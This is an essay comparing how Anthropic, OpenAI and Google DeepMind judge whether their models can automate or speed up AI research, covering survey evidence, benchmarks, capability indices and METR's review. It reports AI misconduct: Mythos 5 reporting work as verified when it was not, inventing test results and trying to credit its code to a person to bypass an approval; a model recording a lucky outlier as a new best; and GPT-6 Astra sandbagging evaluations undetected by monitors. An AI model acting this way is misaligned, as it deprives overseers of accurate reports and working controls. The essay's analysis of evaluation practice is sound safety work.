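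Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It called the case for this conclusion weaker than for any earlier model, placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone", and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. Because of that doubt, it wrote the promised sabotage risk report anyway and put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but wrote "Yikes" at the decision to go ahead based on an employee survey, though he rated every other company's system as worse.

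### The verdict under the new wording

The second verdict is much clearer. The summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, describes Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research in the fields the threshold covers, and puts the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low". The detailed section is slightly more cautious, saying that the model is not at that point "or very close to" it, and that this is getting harder to show with concrete tests.

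Anthropic reused the SWE-bench result, the two sets of research tasks and the survey, and added a record of how fast its models had been improving. Its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady over the past year, but it had low confidence in this.

The argument now was that Opus 4.6 cannot replace a whole team, because it cannot replace an entry-level researcher and a team does everything an entry-level researcher does and more. That inference is sound, and it makes the survey stronger evidence, because even staff who were unsure whether the model could replace a junior colleague would presumably have been surer that it could not replace the entire research department. But a model also reaches the threshold if it dramatically speeds up the work of such teams, which it could do without replacing anyone, and the inference does not rule that out.

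| Evidence on Opus 4.6 | Replacing an entry-level researcher | Replacing whole teams | Doubling the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores on research tasks | Can't rule it out | Can't rule it out | Can't rule it out |
| Staff doubt that it could replace a junior | Main evidence, but open to dispute | Stronger, since a team's work includes a junior's | Weak |
| Trouble with week-long projects and priorities | Strong, unless better tools fix it | Stronger, since senior staff do more of this | Moderate, since people can still do this part |
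| Staff report doubled output | No bearing | No bearing | Relevant, but far short of a doubling |
| Steady past improvement | No bearing | No bearing | The most direct evidence, held with low confidence |

Between the two verdicts, Anthropic removed the AI research threshold that the model was close to. As a result, the model's distance from the nearest threshold went from unclear to comfortable, even though Anthropic had run no important new tests and had not changed its view of the model.

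The new threshold for sabotage covers part of the old concern. In the same document, but separately from its verdict on automated research, Anthropic found that some of its models had reached this threshold, and it argued that its safeguards kept this risk very low too.

### METR's review of the second verdict

METR reviewed the automated-research section over the following two months, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. In May it published two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In both, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

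Much of the criticism concerns the survey. The lowest estimate employees could give was that a replacement within three months was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether fifteen people each saw a 1% chance or a 45% chance. METR rated this a significant problem and suggested adding an option for chances below 1%. The problem weakens the launch verdict more than the verdict METR was criticizing. A 45% chance that a model could soon replace a junior researcher would be alarming under the entry-level clause, but it would imply a much smaller chance that the model could replace everyone.

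METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI affects their own productivity. It had run randomized trials on this with programmers, and in its experience people are poorly calibrated about the effect. In the best-known trial, developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, their estimate that AI doubled their output is also too high.

METR rated several other problems as minor. One was the small sample of sixteen people. Another was the survey's wording. Respondents saw the safety level under discussion in the title and read in the opening line that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The table with the main question was introduced as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. This wording could nudge people towards a low answer, and so could the follow-up conversations, which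 Anthropic held only with the five people whose answers had implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only seen summaries of them.

One of those five never changed their answer to a no. Anthropic judged that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted them among those who did not think the threshold had been met. METR objected in its original review that this counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered. One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall result, but "none of the participants" is a stronger phrase than the data supported, and these answers were the main evidence for the verdict.

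METR's most important objection, which is unrelated to the survey, was that AI could dramatically speed up research before it automated all of it. Progress could become far faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic's threshold allows for this case, but Anthropic's argument dealt only with full automation. Anthropic could have pointed out that doubling researchers' output is well short of doubling progress, but it did not.

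METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but found none in the section. Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for those fields, which METR thought was likely correct.

If METR had seen only the Risk Report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted it because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. These are good reasons, but most of that use came after Anthropic had reached its verdict, and a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

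METR removed two complaints from the updated review and expected Anthropic to correct both problems. The first was about the missing answer. The second, smaller complaint was that employees had been asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out "modest", which made their doubts sound stronger than they were. METR kept its other objections and its conclusion, and recommended that people read the original. Anthropic could veto publication under the pilot arrangement but made no redactions.

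### Mythos Preview: a faster pace with a human cause

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first new model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that the model had not reached the threshold, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The private research tasks no longer counted towards the decision.

The survey had also become less important. Of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance of this within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the people who gave those answers, but this time it didn't. The first answers about Opus 4.6 had been nearly the same, with five out of 16 employees saying that a replacement was likely or already possible, although Mythos Preview was much more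 capable by almost every other measure. If the survey can't detect a jump of that size, it probably can't show how close a model is to the threshold.

The main reason for the verdict was instead the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. After talking to staff and watching them use the model, the officer concluded that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, particularly the senior ones. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this, because the model did so well on anything clear enough to make a formal test. It offered three examples of failure:

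- While writing a technical tutorial, the model made one factual error after another. It corrected them when the user pointed them out, but did not check its claims before writing them down.
- Asked whether Anthropic's own programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, it gave two confident, contradictory explanations. A single test call, which it ran only when the user asked, settled the question.
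- After finishing a task to make some code faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

A good researcher would rarely make these mistakes, and Anthropic had several people working full time on such problems. The examples support the claim that the model can't replace Anthropic's researchers, but they are much weaker evidence about how much it speeds up their work.

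For that, Anthropic introduced a capability index, adapted from one by Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that places the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on a single scale. A model doesn't have to take every test, so Anthropic could combine results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. It then plotted its best models' scores over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divided the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

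Anthropic meant this measurement as a new way to rule the threshold out. If capabilities aren't improving faster than before, AI can't be making them improve faster. But the first time Anthropic published the measurement, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so saturation was still a problem and the model's score had a wide margin of error. And a doubled slope means doubled progress only if each point on the index represents an equal amount of progress. Still, Anthropic could no longer say that the pace was unchanged, so it had to argue that AI was not the cause, and it gave four reasons.

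The first was that the gains came from human research. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. This is the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details secret and shared more of them only with external reviewers.

Another reason was that any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the faster pace wasn't evidence of what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. That is true, but it doesn't support concluding that the threshold wasn't met, because the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

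Anthropic also argued from researcher uplift. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity about fourfold compared with using no AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Suppose that the speed of progress, *s*, grows as a fixed power of uplift, *u*:

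$$s = u^{\varepsilon}$$

If it takes a 40-fold uplift to double the pace, then *ε* is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift multiplies the pace by about 1.3. On that assumption the model was far from the threshold. But if *ε* is 0.5, a fourfold uplift is enough to double the pace. The verdict therefore depends on the value of *ε*, which is hard to measure and which no benchmark provides.

The last reason was that Mythos Preview's early successes were smaller than they had seemed. In the first weeks of internal use, several people credited the model with a major research contribution of its own. Anthropic checked these claims and found that the contributions were real, but that in some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. The company acknowledged that it had followed up only on positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

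External testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, unlike much AI research, and the model still showed poor judgment about which of its ideas were good.

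### Mythos 5: failures in daily use

Anthropic's next two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could apply its earlier verdict to them. It could not do that for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Mythos 5 assessed the threshold afresh and again concluded that the model had not crossed it, because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and there was no sustained doubling of progress that the company could attribute to AI.

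For the first ground, Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. Claude grouped the results, and Anthropic published an example from each of five groups.

| Failure | Uses out of 886 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 | Declared a software release healthy after checking for one type of error and missing many others |
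| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 | Called a rebuilt revenue report "verified end-to-end", though it failed as soon as the user ran it |
| Worked around a block | 9 | Tried to credit its code to a person so that the change would need one approval instead of two |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | Built a screenshot tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting, although its notes named a safer one |
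| Invented details | 3 | Reported a security flaw after a test session in which it had tested nothing |

The table is better evidence than three anecdotes because it gives some idea of how often the model makes mistakes. The largest group makes up less than 5% of the uses. A company couldn't leave its systems to an employee who even occasionally invented test results, so the examples count against full replacement, though there is no matching figure for human engineers. But a model that makes such mistakes in one use out of 20 could still save a great deal of time in the other 19, so the table has little bearing on the second ground.

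For that one, Anthropic used the index again, on which Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9. Both scores were above the line that earlier models had followed, by a similar amount. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had begun to speed up its own development, each new model should rise further above the line than the last. Because the gap had not grown, Anthropic interpreted the April result as a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

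That reading is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4 and overlaps heavily with Mythos Preview's, so the data fit either a single jump or a line that had become somewhat steeper. Anthropic's other evidence on the pace of research was mostly unpublished. The company said AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment, and that the overall effect was well short of a doubling.

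METR tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's capabilities with these tasks. METR too thought that progress looked roughly on trend, partly because of information Anthropic had shared. In the passage Anthropic quotes, METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks, and that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

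## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement

Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research in February 2026. OpenAI still has one, but it is defined by the assistance a model provides, so a model can reach it without being able to do anyone's whole job.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy, sets a High and a Critical level for each of three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at Critical could create a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

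The wording of the two levels dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach and published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because a new model had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's verdicts that autumn still used the two levels, and in September its definition of Critical for cybersecurity had not changed since 2025.

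### An engineer for every researcher

A model reaches High for self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline.

A model could reach OpenAI's High level without being able to replace any employee, if researchers achieved as much with it as they would with a good engineer assisting them. Research engineers build and run experiments, while researchers mostly decide which ones are worth running. An assistant can also ask questions, make mistakes and hand back work that is too hard. A model that repaired broken experiments overnight and wrote most of the code could therefore qualify, even if it couldn't suggest what to try next and someone had to check its work each morning.

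OpenAI gives no figure for how much that is, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Counting only the hours a researcher saves will underestimate both the imagined engineer's contribution and the model's. A researcher who spends 20 hours a week on engineering can save at most 20 hours, but the engineer works a full week and would spend part of it on experiments that the researcher would never have had time for.

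Limited computing power makes the High level easier to reach. If every researcher had an engineer as an assistant, many of the new experiments would have to wait for chips. An excellent assistant would then have nearly the same effect as a mediocre one, so a model could match the engineer's impact without matching the engineer's skill.

The fixed 2024 baseline also makes High easier to reach over time. Suppose the imagined engineer would raise a researcher's output by 50%, and each generation of models raises it by 10% over the previous one. The total gain is 46% after four generations and 61% after five, so the fifth generation reaches High although it is only 10% better than the fourth. If each generation were measured against its predecessor, none would reach High. Gains from better software around the models and from staff's growing skill in using them also count.

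A fixed baseline makes sense because the danger depends on the overall pace of research, and a moving baseline would hide a gradual acceleration. But staff have to compare their work with conditions they remember less well each year, and anyone hired since 2024 never worked at OpenAI under those conditions.

A High verdict on self-improvement has modest requirements. OpenAI must protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard, but it lists no other specific safeguard for this category. In biology, High also requires protection against misuse before release. A High verdict in any category calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. By July 2026, OpenAI was already treating its new models as High in biology and cybersecurity, so they had to meet the same security standard and needed the same report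 whatever the verdict on self-improvement.

### Critical: a superhuman researcher or a fivefold pace

Critical requires a model that is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, meant to give early notice, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, an improvement like the one from its reasoning model o1 to o3 would take four weeks.

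The leading indicator is a substitution clause that requires the model to outperform any human researcher. The lagging indicator is an acceleration clause, and it is stricter than Anthropic's. Progress has to be five times as fast, compared with twice as fast in Anthropic's clause. OpenAI also has to have observed the speed-up rather than expect it, and the model must be "causing" the improvement rather than be a plausible cause of it.

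Taken literally, the lagging indicator is also hard for any one model to meet. If a new generation arrives every four weeks, the model that started the acceleration is about six generations behind after half a year, and its successors are doing the work. An evaluator therefore has to read "the model" to mean a line of successive models.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also promises to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

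OpenAI is trying to build something close to what the leading indicator describes. Its September 2026 *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. Keeping people involved would not by itself keep a model below Critical, because the leading indicator concerns what a model is able to do. A superhuman AI researcher would meet it even if OpenAI had a person approve every experiment.

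### The tests up to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI begins its assessments with automated tests. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold, a score that suggests a model may have reached the level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the scores and other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or it can ask for deeper research. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

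GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, was the first public model that OpenAI found to meet High for self-improvement. The verdict on every earlier release, from GPT-5 in August 2025 onwards, was therefore lower or absent. OpenAI's 2026 releases compare as follows:

| Model | Month | Self-improvement | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | Below High | High | High |
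| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions | August | Below High | High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Below High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Below High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High | Critical | High |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the July verdicts, and OpenAI repeated them for the new versions in August. OpenAI also replaced its self-improvement tests for GPT-5.6. One of the old tests, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated, and another, OPQA, turned out to contain some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. A model loses points on such problems however capable it is, so they make the case for ruling out a capability level look stronger than it is.

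OpenAI used the new tests again for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five:

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
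| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours on one chip | Share of the gap to a fully tuned version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among a set of strong solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to a research engineer's daily work. Experienced OpenAI researchers had needed hours to days to fix each bug. In a few tasks, the model must rediscover misbehavior that researchers had found in earlier models, without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold for High, but does not state the threshold in its discussion of the result.

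The other scores need some care as well. In the NanoGPT test, the score is

$$\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where *t* is the training time, and results below zero count as zero. A score of 50% means that training is twice as fast as the baseline, and 90% means ten times as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times as fast. A gain of ten points therefore matters much more near the top of the scale than near the bottom. PostTrainBench Lite has a ceiling: a model that matches the fully tuned version scores 1, and one that beats it also scores 1.

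OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed strongly on kernels and was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at training small models. It cautioned that speeding up a small training run doesn't show that a model can design and operate a very large one. That is a good objection to the claim that the model could replace OpenAI's researchers. It matters less for the High level, because an assistant can be very useful without being in charge of a large training run.

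The debugging result raises a similar problem. One failed test can show that a model doesn't meet a substitution clause, but an assistance clause depends on the model's total effect, so strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. If GPT-6 Astra fixed four bugs out of five and also wrote faster kernels than most engineers, its total contribution might match the imagined assistant's. OpenAI would presumably answer that debugging improves early. It expects debugging tasks to be an early sign of gains in research ability, partly because they require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. A model that does well on kernels but falls short on debugging gives some reason to doubt this bridging assumption.

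None of the five tests has a researcher work with the model. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra's self-improvement capabilities reports no staff survey and no trial comparing researchers with and without the model, although OpenAI's clause is about the difference the model makes to their work. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their output. That estimate was not relevant to Anthropic's entry-level clause, but it would have been among the most relevant evidence under OpenAI's wording.

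OpenAI's suite for GPT-6 Astra contains no test of replicating published research either, but the biology part of the assessment does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked agents to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. On six of these tasks, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing an AI model from a paper is machine-learning research whatever the model is for, so the result is also relevant to self-improvement.

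### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI gave its first High verdict to a public model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used to assess High self-improvement separately from those provided for information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, does not.

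OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model meeting High that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. That possibility matters more for self-improvement than for biology or cybersecurity, because a model can speed up OpenAI's research when only the company's own researchers use it. The framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI promises public results only for major deployments.

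Mowshowitz expected the verdict, given the model's abilities, and praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging". He thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value but would not be enough if the danger were greatest. The admission also added fairly little to OpenAI's obligations, because GPT-6.2 Astra was already at Critical for cybersecurity, which has stricter requirements than High for self-improvement. The verdict fits Karnofsky's view that companies judge their models more honestly when an unwelcome finding has milder consequences for them, though a single verdict can't confirm it.

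### "Cannot rule out" in cybersecurity

Three months before that verdict, OpenAI had made its uncertainty about a cybersecurity threshold public. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A model meets that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and preliminary test results from the past few days.

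Before it had an answer, OpenAI tightened network access and encryption, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI continued some work on Astra. Whether this satisfied its promise to halt depends on whether the controls it was introducing that week already met a Critical standard.

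By 1 September, when describing the threshold in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had changed its wording from "might reach" to "meets". The supporting evidence was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra, working without expert guidance, had broken into the official release of a widely used browser after 41 hours in total. It had also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI decided that the threshold had been met even though Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

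OpenAI was similarly cautious about biology, where it treated Astra as High but said that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of four tests for High, two of which may be saturated. OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit on the model's ability. On one test, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% cut-off.

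OpenAI treated self-improvement more simply, concluding that Astra "does not reach our High threshold". It did not say whether it could rule High out, which would be harder to defend. The only score it reported comparing with a cut-off was the debugging score, and it acknowledged that test scores are a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation, when instructed to, without monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra held back on the self-improvement tests, but ruling High out depends on the model having tried, and the framework calls for a conservative upper limit where deliberate underperformance can't be overcome.

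OpenAI therefore did not apply the same standard of proof to self-improvement in September. The difference is defensible for the High level. A model with unrecognized cyber abilities could do damage within days, while failing to recognize High self-improvement would have changed little, because the security controls it requires were already compulsory. This defense doesn't extend to Critical self-improvement, where a mistaken "no" would allow development to continue when OpenAI should have halted it. The August precedent would be valuable there, but OpenAI has not made it a rule in the framework. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for more research when the evidence is unclear, but the 2025 text doesn't require OpenAI to treat a model as Critical in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 policy did contain such a rule for its thresholds.

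### The case against the fivefold speed-up

In May 2026, before either Astra, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticized the Critical level for triggering too late, leaving the decision to OpenAI and lacking measurable terms. The critic dismissed the leading indicator because it takes effect only when a model is already a better AI researcher than any human. Under the lagging indicator, six months at five times the normal speed would allow about three years of progress (strictly, 30 months). This assumes the pace jumps straight to fivefold and stays there, but the critic expected it to keep rising.

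OpenAI can reply that High is meant to give a warning before Critical. It describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made much of the investment in safety and security that Critical will require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged that the High level was "not too high" and that models below it were not frightening with respect to self-improvement. OpenAI also requires additional safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, so it doesn't have to wait for several months of fivefold progress before acting.

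This reply answers only part of the complaint. High and Critical are very far apart, and OpenAI has no level between them. If progress doubled, it could meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI would have no new obligation unless it forecast that Critical was coming. The security that High requires protects a model from theft but does not slow research.

The critic pointed out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or say how many months "several" means. OpenAI's example of four weeks implies that the step from o1 to o3 took 20 weeks in 2024. But OpenAI announced o3 that December and released it the following April, so the length of the step changes by almost four months depending on which date is used. This is hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's own criteria for tracking a risk, which is that tests can measure capabilities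 closely related to the harm.

The critic also argued, too strongly, that a fivefold acceleration might be hidden by measurement error, since even the best-measured trend is uncertain by a factor of three. Epoch AI's estimate of that trend, how quickly training methods become more efficient, has a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Suppose an evaluator measures the pace in 2024 and again later, each time with a threefold range and with independent errors. A measured fivefold speed-up would then mean a true one of roughly 2.3 to 11 times. A measured doubling could mean anything from a slight slowdown to a speed-up of more than four times. The uncertainty is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's threshold of two, which the critic preferred, than for a threshold of five. A lower threshold would trigger earlier, but the verdict would be easier to dispute.

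A common scale for models would help more than a different multiple. One candidate is the capability index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI, and Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index in the GPT-6.2 assessment. OpenAI could state how many points count as a generation and how long the faster pace must last. The critic suggested halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months.

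The critic also called section 4.3 of the framework an escape hatch, because it lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The conditions are stricter than that label suggests. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The change also must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

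The complaint about self-certification is the hardest to answer. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5 used outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. In the September assessment of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio tested biology and Irregular tested cyberattacks, but again no outside evaluator tested self-improvement. The framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI decides that a model warrants it and testers are available.

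METR has tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, so outsiders have some evidence of their own. But a time horizon doesn't measure how much more OpenAI's researchers achieve than they did in 2024, and nobody can measure that without access to the company. An arrangement like the one METR had at Anthropic would let an outsider check the High verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the far more consequential verdict on Critical when it comes.

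## Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires progress to have already sped up. One of Google DeepMind's two thresholds for AI research has a similar requirement but doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. The other threshold concerns AI replacing Google's own research teams.

The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, and two of them concern machine-learning research:

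| Level | A model reaches it if it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | "has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 | can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | Level 4 |

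The security levels follow RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. Automation has the higher security level because a thief with such a model and enough chips could quickly build far more powerful models. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. It may accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if other companies protect similar models to the same degree. Before releasing a model at either capability level, or using it internally in high-risk ways, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

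Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025 (version 2.0), September 2025 (version 3.0) and April 2026 (version 3.1). Under version 2.0, the company judged its models against levels called "uplift" and "autonomy". Version 3.0 used the current names, "acceleration" and "automation", and version 3.1 left the wording of both levels unchanged.

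The April revision changed when the safeguards apply. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the safeguards for these two levels covered external release and "large scale internal deployment". They now cover "high-risk" internal deployment, and the framework's examples include using a model to automate machine-learning research. The safeguards would therefore apply now if ten employees used a model to automate experiments, which might not have counted as large-scale deployment before.

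### What the wording leaves open

The words "has been used" mean that a model reaches the acceleration level only after somebody uses it for research and progress speeds up. A model that could triple the pace of research stays below the level until then. Anthropic's doubling test, by contrast, also counts acceleration that the company expects. Google's level requires that the model's use caused the faster progress, which can be hard to establish. If Google's researchers work with several models and a lot of custom software, an evaluator has to decide how much of any speed-up to credit to the newest model.

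"Substantially" leaves the most room for judgment. Google DeepMind gives no multiple, so one evaluator could accept a 30% speed-up and another could require a doubling. It also does not specify which years the "historical rates" cover, so evaluators can disagree about the baseline, as they can under Anthropic's current wording.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why these levels have no numerical threshold. The scenarios behind them include AI progress outrunning human oversight, and untrustworthy models subtly undermining the research they help with. Nothing like this has happened before, so there are no historical data for calculating how much acceleration would be dangerous. Google DeepMind instead set the levels where it judged, "in a holistic sense", that stronger safeguards would be needed. The lack of data is a fair reason for not deriving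 a precise figure from the risk, but a company can still choose a round number so that everyone knows what it will count as reaching a level.

"Any team" is ambiguous. On a demanding reading, a model reaches the automation level only if it could replace whichever team Google picked, while on a lenient reading it only needs to be able to replace one team, perhaps a small one with unusually routine work.

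The demanding reading fits the grammar better and also fits the reason for the high security level. A model that could replace every team could improve AI without people, but replacing only the team that filters training data would not be enough. A cautious evaluator might prefer the lenient reading because it gives an earlier warning. Under either reading, the model has to do the team's work "fully", which is as strict a requirement here as in Anthropic's entry-level clause.

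Whether a model meets the cost condition depends on which costs the evaluator counts. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year in salaries and uses $90 million worth of chips for its experiments. Models that do the same work cost $30 million to run and need the same experiments. The models cost three times as much as the people, which is hardly comparable, but the total rises only from $100 million to $120 million. "All-inclusive" favors comparing the totals, so a model can more easily replace a team that spends heavily on experiments. A model could also reach the level because prices fall, without becoming more capable.

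### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then investigates how close the model is and prepares a response.

An alert threshold doesn't have to be a test score. For the two research levels, version 3.0 allowed Google DeepMind to base the threshold on the company's own progress in accelerating research "rather than on evaluation scores". Version 3.1 still lets the company use its own progress to judge the research levels, and it allows expert assessments and other information to count for every critical level.

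There is a good argument for using Google's own experience with a model as evidence. With biological weapons or cyberattacks, an attacker may work harder to get dangerous help from a model than the evaluator did, so the evaluator has to allow a wide margin. In AI research, Google is itself among the heaviest users. Google DeepMind doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into such research, so its own experience should show roughly how much a model can contribute. This evidence also suits the acceleration level, which concerns a real effect on research. However, outsiders can't examine it unless the company publishes it.

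The November 2025 cybersecurity verdict on Gemini 3 Pro shows how an alert works. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then gave it 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. It completed none of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

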